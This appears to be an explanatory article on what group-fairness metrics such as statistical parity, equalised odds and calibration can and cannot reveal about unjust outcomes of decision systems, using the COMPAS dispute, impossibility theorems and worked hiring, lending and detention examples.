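# Limits of group-fairness metrics for detecting unjust outcomes of AI systems

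## What group-fairness metrics measure and what they are used to detect

A group-fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision system treats two or more groups of people on average. The members of each group usually share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination, and such groups are usually called protected groups. Lenders, employers, insurers and courts rely on software that learns from past cases to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) collects cases in which such software harmed people who were already disadvantaged. Checking a system for discrimination is difficult because companies often keep the model and its training data secret. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that an outsider may have only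 the scores, and can then do little more than compare them with group membership and with what later happened. Group-fairness metrics need only these three kinds of data, which partly explains their popularity.

Auditors compute group-fairness metrics to detect unjust outcomes, meaning results that wrong people. Discrimination can produce such outcomes, as when a lender turns women away because they are women. Error can too. Australia's "robodebt" system, one of Baumann's cases, miscalculated social-security overpayments and pursued vulnerable citizens for repayment. Decisions also wrong people when they are made for no reason or deny someone a benefit they are legally entitled to. Philosophers disagree about which inequalities are just. Hertweck and Heitz's *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* explains that some accept only inequalities that do not stem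 from brute luck, such as birth into a wealthy family, while John Rawls defended certain others. On any of these views, a person can have a complaint that has nothing to do with how other groups fare. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, therefore separates an individual's reasons for objecting to a decision scheme from the reasons for objecting to differences between groups. Group-fairness metrics directly measure only differences between groups.

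### The confusion matrix

Suppose a company uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview. Each applicant is either qualified or unqualified, and the model either selects or rejects them. The four possible combinations form a table called a confusion matrix. A qualified applicant whom the model selects is a true positive (TP), and one whom it rejects is a false negative (FN). An unqualified applicant whom it selects is a false positive (FP), and one whom it rejects is a true negative (TN). The model predicts whether an applicant is qualified from features such as experience and test scores, after training on past applicants whom the company recorded as qualified or unqualified. That recorded value is called the target, or label.

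Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200, so their base rates (the share of each group that actually has the predicted trait) are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected (FN) | 100 | 40 |
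| Unqualified, selected (FP) | 100 | 160 |
| Unqualified, rejected (TN) | 400 | 640 |

"Positive" here means a favorable outcome for the applicant. In other settings, a "positive" is a person the system marks as likely to default or reoffend. In *Classification*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) call this switch a frequent source of confusion. A false negative in hiring denies someone an opportunity, while a false positive in court may send someone to jail for a crime they were never going to commit.

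### From counts to metrics

Software packages offer many metrics (Hertweck and Heitz cite one toolkit that reportedly has more than 71), but most are variations on a few ratios of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B | Name for equality across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 32% | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Equalised odds, together with equal false positive rates |
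| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% | Equalised odds, together with equal true positive rates |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% | Predictive parity |

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity or independence, requires equal selection rates regardless of who is qualified. The model in the example fails it by 18 percentage points. One can also express the gap as an impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate: 32 / 50 = 0.64. In 1978 US employment regulators adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for this ratio. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is well below 0.8. Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some respect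 that the auditor considers a legitimate ground for the decision, such as credit history.

Under equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues defined, the chance of selection may depend on whether an applicant is qualified, but equally qualified applicants must have the same chance in every group. The example satisfies this exactly, since qualified applicants have an 80% chance and unqualified applicants a 20% chance in every group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. According to Barocas and colleagues, error rates matter because they show who is harmed by the system's mistakes.

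Predictive parity compares the share of selected people in each group who turned out to be qualified. Hertweck and Heitz trace the idea to the "outcome test" of the economist Gary Becker. If a bank lends to men whose estimated chance of repayment exceeds 30% but to women only when it exceeds 70%, the women who get loans will repay more often than the men. An investigator who cannot see the two cut-offs may infer them from the repayment records, though the inference can be wrong. In the hiring example, 80% of the selected members of group A are qualified, compared with only 50% in group B, so the outcome test suggests that the model held group A to the higher standard. The four-fifths rule, applied to the same 2,000 decisions, points to group B as the disadvantaged one.

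The base rates account for the whole discrepancy. Write *p* for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

selection rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

precision = TPR × *p* / [TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)]

For group A, the selection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and precision is 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%. For group B, the selection rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and precision is 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%. TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the differences in selection rate and precision come only from the base rate *p*. For the same reason, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all the criteria at once when base rates differ.

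Calibration applies to models that give each person a score instead of a plain yes or no. A score is calibrated in every group if, among the members of any group *g* who receive the score *r*, the outcome occurs at the rate *r*:

P(qualified | score = *r*, group = *g*) = *r*

Suppose the hiring model gave a score of 0.8 to everyone it selected and 0.2 to everyone it rejected. These scores would be accurate for group A, where 80% of the selected and 20% of the rejected are qualified, but too high for group B, where the figures are 50% and about 6%. Calibration resembles predictive parity, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose a calibrated score has two values above the cut-off, 0.6 and 0.9. If three quarters of one group's selected members score 0.9 and only one quarter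 of the other's do, precision is 82.5% in the first group and 67.5% in the second. Barocas and colleagues add that ordinary training tends to produce roughly calibrated scores for any group the model can recognise from its data, even if nobody aimed at fairness. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that the developers tried to make the model fair.

### What auditors use the numbers for

*Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, a software library that computes group-fairness metrics, links these metrics to two kinds of harm. Allocation harms occur when a system distributes opportunities or resources differently across groups, such as when a hiring tool advances men's résumés regardless of qualification. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for one group, such as when face recognition fails more often on dark skin. The guide recommends selection rates for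 detecting allocation harms and error rates for detecting both kinds.

In practice, auditors usually reduce the comparison to one figure, either the largest difference between any two groups or the smallest ratio. Baumann distinguishes a criterion, which a system either meets or does not, from a metric, which measures how far the system falls short. Reducing the comparison to one figure leaves out much of the detail. In the online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, a hiring model trained on invented data selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. The smallest ratio between these rates is 0.48, but that figure alone does not identify the groups being compared. In the same test, false negative rates range from 19% for men to 36% for non-binary applicants, while precision varies only from 77% to 82%. The tutorial treats the gap in selection rates as a reason to investigate,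 but does not call it a problem without further context.

### Where the metrics came from

Group-fairness formulas are older than the AI systems auditors now apply them to. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, the tests that schools and employers used came under public scrutiny, and psychologists tried to define test bias. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the work that followed. T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service proposed that a test is biased for a group if the prediction line shared by all groups consistently overestimates or underestimates that group's later results. She compared college grades with scores on the SAT, the US college entrance test, at three institutions and found little evidence of bias.

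Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that one should judge how a test is used rather than the test itself. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who are truly qualified, should be the same in every group. (In the hiring example this ratio is 500 / 500 = 1.0 for group A and 320 / 200 = 1.6 for group B, so group B is ahead on Thorndike's measure, as it is on the outcome test.) In 1973 Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had set out what is now called equalised odds. Research then nearly stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this partly to the lack of a clear way to choose among the competing definitions. In 2001 Cole wrote that the research had not "supplied any analyses to unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness".

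Employment law has used a simpler metric, the four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set it out in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), published in August of that year. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the employment title of the Civil Rights Act applies to adverse impact from AI hiring tools. A proposal to rescind the guidelines later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers are still liable under the Civil Rights Act for disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group from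 a practice that is neutral on its face.

Computer scientists had been building versions of statistical parity into learning algorithms since about 2009, but public debate over fairness metrics began in 2016. That year, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores met predictive parity. The two sides were using different metrics from the table above, and Chouldechova proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Hardt and colleagues published equalised odds in 2016.

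### Two ways for a metric to fail as a detector

All these metrics depend on which groups someone chooses to compare. Hertweck and Heitz observe that an audit of women and men will not find unfair treatment of non-binary people. The metrics also work with averages. Hertweck and Heitz defend this because single decisions often go wrong by chance, and averaging reveals systematic patterns. But the 80% true positive rate in group B gives no information about the 40 qualified people the model rejected, or why it rejected them. Finally, the metrics require equality between groups, which a system can achieve at any level. Hardt and colleagues note that a model which gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalised odds, so the company could pass by rejecting all 2,000 applicants.

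Statistical parity can fail to detect unfair selection, as in a case that Barocas and colleagues describe. Suppose the company carefully selects the 500 qualified people in group A but draws 500 names from group B by lot. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Yet the lottery passes over about 100 of the 200 qualified people in group B, while every qualified person in group A gets an interview. Barocas and colleagues also describe a later harm, in which the carelessly chosen recruits do worse in the job and leave their group with a bad record.

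A group-fairness metric can also flag a model when nothing is wrong. A flawless hiring model, which selects every qualified applicant and nobody else, would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.40, lower than the 0.64 of the model that gets one applicant in five wrong. Hardt and colleagues use the flawless predictor to argue against statistical parity, since a decision that matches the truth in every case "can hardly be considered discriminatory". But the low ratio is a false alarm only if the company's record of who is qualified is sound and no injustice explains why so few people in group B qualified. The counts in the table cannot show whether either condition holds.

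## What a gap between groups shows and what it does not

A gap in a group-fairness metric can arise because a system treats groups unequally or because the groups differ in ways that an even-handed system would detect. The 2016 dispute over the COMPAS risk score was about which explanation was right, and neither side's figures could settle it.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS relies on a questionnaire about prior arrests, work, housing, substance use, personality, and crime among friends and family. The questionnaire has no question about race. Defendants receive a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

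ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used scores from 2013 and 2014 that journalists obtained from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They kept only the scores given before trial and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some municipal offences. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

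| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants, who had fewer false positives and more false negatives.

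The table roughly supports Northpointe's reply about predictive parity, since precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The groups differ more for low scores, where 65% of the Black defendants did not reoffend, compared with 71% of the white defendants. In a separate rebuttal, Anthony Flores and colleagues checked calibration and found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

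*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had assembled the two-year data incorrectly, which raised the overall measured rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts precision, on which Northpointe based its case, but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction.

The journalists also ran a regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. But the regression left out other things the questionnaire covers, such as work and housing, so it cannot isolate the effect of race.

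The gap in false positive rates matters to defendants if judges act on the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone above the cut-off gets a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of Black and white defendants differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time is one year, ProPublica's gap of 21 percentage points means that Black defendants who would not reoffend get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

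### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides had described the same table correctly. To see why their criteria pull apart, take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision and FNR for the false negative rate. The group has *Np* reoffenders, of whom the system catches a share 1 − FNR, so TP = *Np*(1 − FNR). It has *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend, so FP = *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR. From the formula for precision, FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting the two counts and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

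FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate. With ProPublica's counts, this gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.23 for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were identical, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio is 1.91, because the lower false negative rate for Black defendants widens the gap by more than their higher precision narrows it.

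Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and suggested a score of 7. Chouldechova found a large imbalance there too.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: each score is accurate in every group.
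- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

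(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The left side of the last equation is then the same for both groups, so *p* must be too. The only exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the fraction on the left is undefined and every prediction is correct.

When groups have equal base rates, a score that assigns everyone the shared base rate satisfies all three conditions, but it cannot distinguish between people. The theorem does not guarantee that a more informative score will satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as to software.

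*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a researcher's blog post, points out that calibration by group is compatible with equal error rates, so the theorem is described too broadly when it is sometimes summarised as a conflict between the two. In the hiring example from the previous section, the model selected 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, whose base rates were 50% and 20%. If its selected applicants receive a score of 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and its rejected applicants 0.2 and about 0.06, each score matches the share of its recipients who are qualified. A cut-off of 0.4 then reproduces the original decisions, with equal error rates. However, qualified applicants average 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B, so the score breaks Kleinberg's balance condition. Precision also remains unequal.

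Statistical parity and equalised odds conflict for a related reason. A group's selection rate equals FPR + *p*(TPR − FPR), where *p* is its base rate. Under equalised odds, only *p* can differ between groups, so the selection rates match only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, which makes the model no better than chance. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give an invented mortgage example in which 33% of experienced workers but only 10% of young workers repay on time. A model that preselects 30% of good risks and 30% of bad risks in both groups passes both tests but is useless to the bank. Bargh et al. recommend examining base rates before relying on statistical parity.

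These results mean that critics could have called COMPAS biased whatever score Northpointe had built, unless it predicted perfectly. If the company had equalised the error rates, critics could have pointed to unequal precision. The theorems do not establish which complaint is better, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a way of choosing.

### People far from the cut-off

Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is at least 50%. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and each defendant's risk is either 20% or 60%.

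| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The court treats equally risky people alike and makes no mistakes about risk. Yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A, and the false negative rate is more than twice as high in group B, a pattern similar to the one ProPublica found. The differences come from the 800 low-risk people in group B. Of the 720 members of the group who would not reoffend, 640 are at 20% risk, and the court was never close to detaining them. Including them in the denominator lowers the group's false positive rate.

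Marginal defendants are those close enough to a court's cut-off that moving it slightly would change their treatment. If the court holds one group to a harsher standard, that group's marginal defendants will be less risky than the other group's. But error rates average over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, so they depend heavily on how risk is spread within each group. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that it makes error rates poor evidence of discrimination. The same is true of every other metric computed from a confusion matrix.

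To show how misleading the false positive rate can be, they imagine that prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws against Black people who pose little risk of violence. In the example above, suppose this brings 1,500 more members of group A before the court, all at 20% risk, and the court releases them all. Since 1,200 of them would not reoffend, the denominator of the group's false positive rate grows from 600 to 1,800, and the rate falls from 33% to 11%, the same as group B's. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would see an improvement, even though the court still detains the same 500 people and 1,500 others now have an arrest on their record.

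A higher false positive rate for one group does not necessarily mean that a model has worse information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined this using Broward County data and a model that predicts arrests for violent offences. They measured its predictive power by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than random guessing.

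In the same data, 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence, so the distributions of estimated risk differed and a single cut-off had to produce unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped to cause such differences, but deny that this makes an estimate of someone's current risk inaccurate.

Infra-marginality explains how a fair rule can produce a gap between groups, but it does not prove that any particular gap arose this way. The explanation assumes that the risk estimates are right, and estimates based on arrests may not be, because arrests are a flawed record of who commits crimes. It also assumes that a single cut-off is the right standard of fairness, which has to be justified separately by weighing the harms and benefits of the decisions. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying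 Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* that nobody can check decisions against true risk if outcomes are known only for people who received bail or a loan. They see better prospects for such checks in areas such as vehicle searches, where officers either find a weapon or do not.

### When a gap is informative

Precision has the same problem. The outcome test for police searches compares hit rates, meaning the share of searches that turn up contraband. Suppose officers search every driver whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 10%. In one group, everyone above this cut-off has a 15% chance. In the other, half have a 15% chance and half a 45% chance. The hit rates are 15% and 30%, so under the outcome test officers wrongly appear to search the first group on weaker suspicion. Camelia Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel studied infra-marginality in policing in 2017 and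 proposed judging the cut-off itself. Biswas and colleagues describe their standard as treating searches as fair if officers apply the same cut-off to everyone's probability of carrying contraband.

In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) studies a common difference between groups that makes gaps inevitable. The ratio of one group's members to the other's at each score rises steadily with the score. In the detention example, there are 0.625 members of group A for each member of group B at 20% risk, and 2.5 at 60%. Statisticians call this pattern a monotone likelihood ratio. Camp reports that Johann Gaebler and Goel found it in 2025 in models built on data about recidivism, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions.

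Suppose that this pattern holds, that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, and that higher scores go with higher rates. Camp proves that at any cut-off which splits both groups, the group with the higher base rate then has

- a higher selection rate,
- a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, and
- equal or higher precision.

The earlier theorems showed that certain criteria cannot hold together. Here calibration rules out equal false positive rates on their own, and likewise equal selection rates. Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps. Either the ratio of the false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of the shares without the outcome.

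COMPAS scores in Broward County approximately satisfy these conditions. In ProPublica's counts, the ratio between the groups' base rates is 1.31, and the ratio between their false negative rates is 1.70. The ratio between the shares who did not reoffend is 1.25, and the ratio between the false positive rates is 1.91. Both error-rate gaps exceed the minimum and run in the direction the theorem predicts for a calibrated score with one cut-off for everybody. An investigator who knew only the base rates and the general shape of the distributions could have predicted which group would have the higher false positive rate.

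Under the theorem, some patterns should also worry an investigator. If police search one group more often yet find contraband less often in it, a single cut-off on accurate risk estimates cannot explain the pattern, provided the likelihood ratio is monotone. The inference depends on that condition, which is hard to verify for true risk. Camp also warns against using the result to set an expected range for gaps, or as an excuse not to check systems for harm.

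Sometimes a gap even makes the wrong group look like the victim. Camp describes a bank that demands much more from Black applicants than from white ones. The outcome test detects this discrimination. But an auditor who compared a repayment model's error rates for the bank's Black and white borrowers would find more false negatives among the white borrowers and might conclude that they were the victims.

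Comparing people who have the same score avoids much of this trouble. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with that score did so more than 60% of the time. Women who scored 7 were about as risky as men who scored 5, and the two-point difference persisted across the scale. The distribution of risk among men and women cannot explain this difference, because the comparison holds the score fixed. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men. According to ProPublica, Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

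### Hedden's coins

In the examples so far, fair rules produced gaps because base rates or risk distributions differed between real or realistic groups. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden uses an artificial case to draw a more general conclusion. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the labelled probability as each person's risk score and predicts that the coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could expect to predict better, and the algorithm does not use the room assignments.

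Suppose the coins fall as follows, with each type landing heads exactly as often as its label implies.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
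| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Unequal base rates do not explain the difference here, since half the coins in each room land heads.

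These two groups are unusual. Under the conditions of Camp's theorem, equal base rates would make the two distributions identical, so there would be no gaps. Hedden grants that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, and that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence how people behave. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is always necessary.

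Hedden's conclusion is only about whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. Treating someone badly for no reason is a different wrong, and so is using a fair prediction cruelly. Calibration is the only criterion that the coin case does not rule out as a requirement of fairness, but the case does not prove that fairness requires it. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects that requirement too, on the ground that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias.

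### Replies to Hedden

One response is to treat the metrics as evidence of unfairness. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. If a system's errors tend to be false positives for one group and false negatives for another, it may be giving the two groups' interests different weight. Hellman regards unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim that they are unfair in themselves.

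On this measure, there are strong grounds to suspect COMPAS, since the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. But the ratios are even further apart in the detention example, at 1.3 for group A and 0.2 for group B, although the court applies the same cut-off to everybody and so balances the two errors in the same way at every level of risk. A lopsided ratio is a reason to examine the cut-offs and the distribution of risk, and that examination may clear the system. This is compatible with Hedden's concession that a violated criterion may be *prima facie* evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on the base rates and on how many cases are clear-cut.

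In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object more directly that predicting what a person will do is morally different from predicting a coin toss. We can learn a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing that coin a thousand times. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to estimate a person's risk from what similar people did. A car insurer that sets a driver's premium by the driver's own record treats the driver as an individual, while one that raises the premium because other people of the same age drive badly charges the driver for how strangers drive.

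Viganò and colleagues argue that predicting a person's behaviour from other people's data is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, such as preventing serious crime. Even then, the practice may be fair only if the harm of mistaken predictions is spread proportionately across groups, which equalised odds could ensure. The coin case would then prove nothing about COMPAS, because the labels on the coins are not based on other people's data. Critics such as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer reply that judging people on their own record also relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalising from someone's own past is different from generalising from other people's.

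Their argument shows only that equalised odds might be necessary for systems like COMPAS. They leave open what "proportionate" harm means and which metric would capture it. A second version of Hedden's argument also poses a problem for theirs. It applies to any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan. If the people it scores are randomly assigned to two rooms, error rates may well differ between the rooms by chance, yet the algorithm has not wronged anyone because of their room. This is true even if the algorithm learned from other people's data. A defender of equalised odds can reply that the criterion was only meant for groups such as races, whose members share a history of bad treatment. The random rooms would then not be a counterexample, but the restriction needs its own justification.

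Another defence starts from what people would want for themselves. An arrangement is envy-free if nobody would prefer to be treated as a member of the other group. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, identify conditions under which envy-freeness is equivalent to equal error rates. In the COMPAS figures, a Black defendant who will not reoffend has a 45% chance of a medium or high score, and might reasonably envy a white defendant who will not reoffend, whose chance is 23%.

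In the detention example, however, whether anyone has reason to envy the other group depends on which people are compared. A law-abiding member of group A has a 33% chance of detention, compared with 11% in group B. But a member of group A at 60% risk would gain nothing by changing groups, because the court detains everyone at 60% risk. Equalised odds compares people who will go on to do the same thing, whereas a single cut-off compares people about whom the court has the same evidence. Someone who thinks that innocent people are owed equal protection from mistakes will favour equalised odds, while opponents can reply that the court cannot know in advance who will turn out to be innocent. More data on error rates would not resolve this disagreement.

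The philosopher Benjamin Eva accepts that fairness places statistical demands on an algorithm but proposes a different one. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argued in 2022 that a weak form of calibration is not enough. This form requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, even if the score states a different rate. Eva added base-rate tracking as a necessary condition, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates.

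Weak calibration can hold even when scores exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose that, in both groups, 40% of people who score 0.1 reoffend and 60% of people who score 0.9 do. If three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1, the average scores are 0.7 and 0.3, while the base rates are 55% and 45%. The average scores differ by 40 percentage points, but the base rates differ by only 10.

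The coin case satisfies base-rate tracking, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. But Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that these two criteria are incompatible outside trivial cases. With *x* and *y* again standing for the average scores of non-reoffenders and reoffenders, a group with base rate *p* has an average score of *x* + *p*(*y* − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the difference between the groups' average scores is (*y* − *x*) times the difference between their base rates. When the base rates differ, tracking therefore requires *y* − *x* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

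Stewart and colleagues also show that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than full calibration, so every fully calibrated score satisfies it. That includes a calibrated score that a bank bases on postcode alone to turn away creditworthy Black applicants.

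## Why a just and an unjust system can have the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues call most group-fairness metrics oblivious because the metrics use only a person's group, the system's score or decision, and the recorded outcome. They don't take into account which information went into the score or what that information means. Hardt and colleagues proved that two systems can match exactly on all three facts and still seem to deserve different judgements.

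### Two lenders with identical statistics

Their proof compares two invented scenarios, which are easiest to follow as two lenders. Half of each lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In group A 88% of applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 12% would. (The extreme figures keep the algebra simple.)

The ancestry lender knows two things about each applicant. One is a fact about family background, such as the language spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession, which reveals the applicant's group and has no other connection with repayment. The other is a numerical financial record. In both groups, records are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for people who will repay and −1 for people who will default. The most accurate score adds 1 to each record in group A and subtracts 1 from each record in group B. Hardt and colleagues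 say that this looks like "profiling".

The wealth lender knows only each applicant's wealth. Group A is richer, but repayment depends on wealth alone. An applicant with wealth *w* (on a suitable scale) repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2*w*)), regardless of group. The most accurate score is therefore the applicant's wealth, and using it does not seem directly discriminatory.

In group A, the ancestry lender gives scores around 1 + 1 = 2 to the 88% who will repay and around −1 + 1 = 0 to the 12% who will default. In group B, it gives scores around 0 to the 12% who will repay and around −2 to the 88% who will default. Hardt and colleagues give wealth exactly this distribution in each group, so the two lenders' scores have the same distribution and their statistics match.

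People with the same score also repay equally often, whichever group they belong to. Before the ancestry lender sees a record, the log-odds of repayment are 2 in group A and −2 in group B. A record of *x* adds 2*x*. An applicant with score *s* has a record of *s* − 1 in group A and *s* + 1 in group B, so the log-odds become 2 + 2(*s* − 1) = 2*s* in group A and −2 + 2(*s* + 1) = 2*s* in group B. The probability of repayment is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−2*s*)) in both groups, which is the wealth lender's formula.

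If either lender gives a loan to everyone with a score above 0, an auditor will compute the same figures.

| Both lenders | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 92% | 8% |
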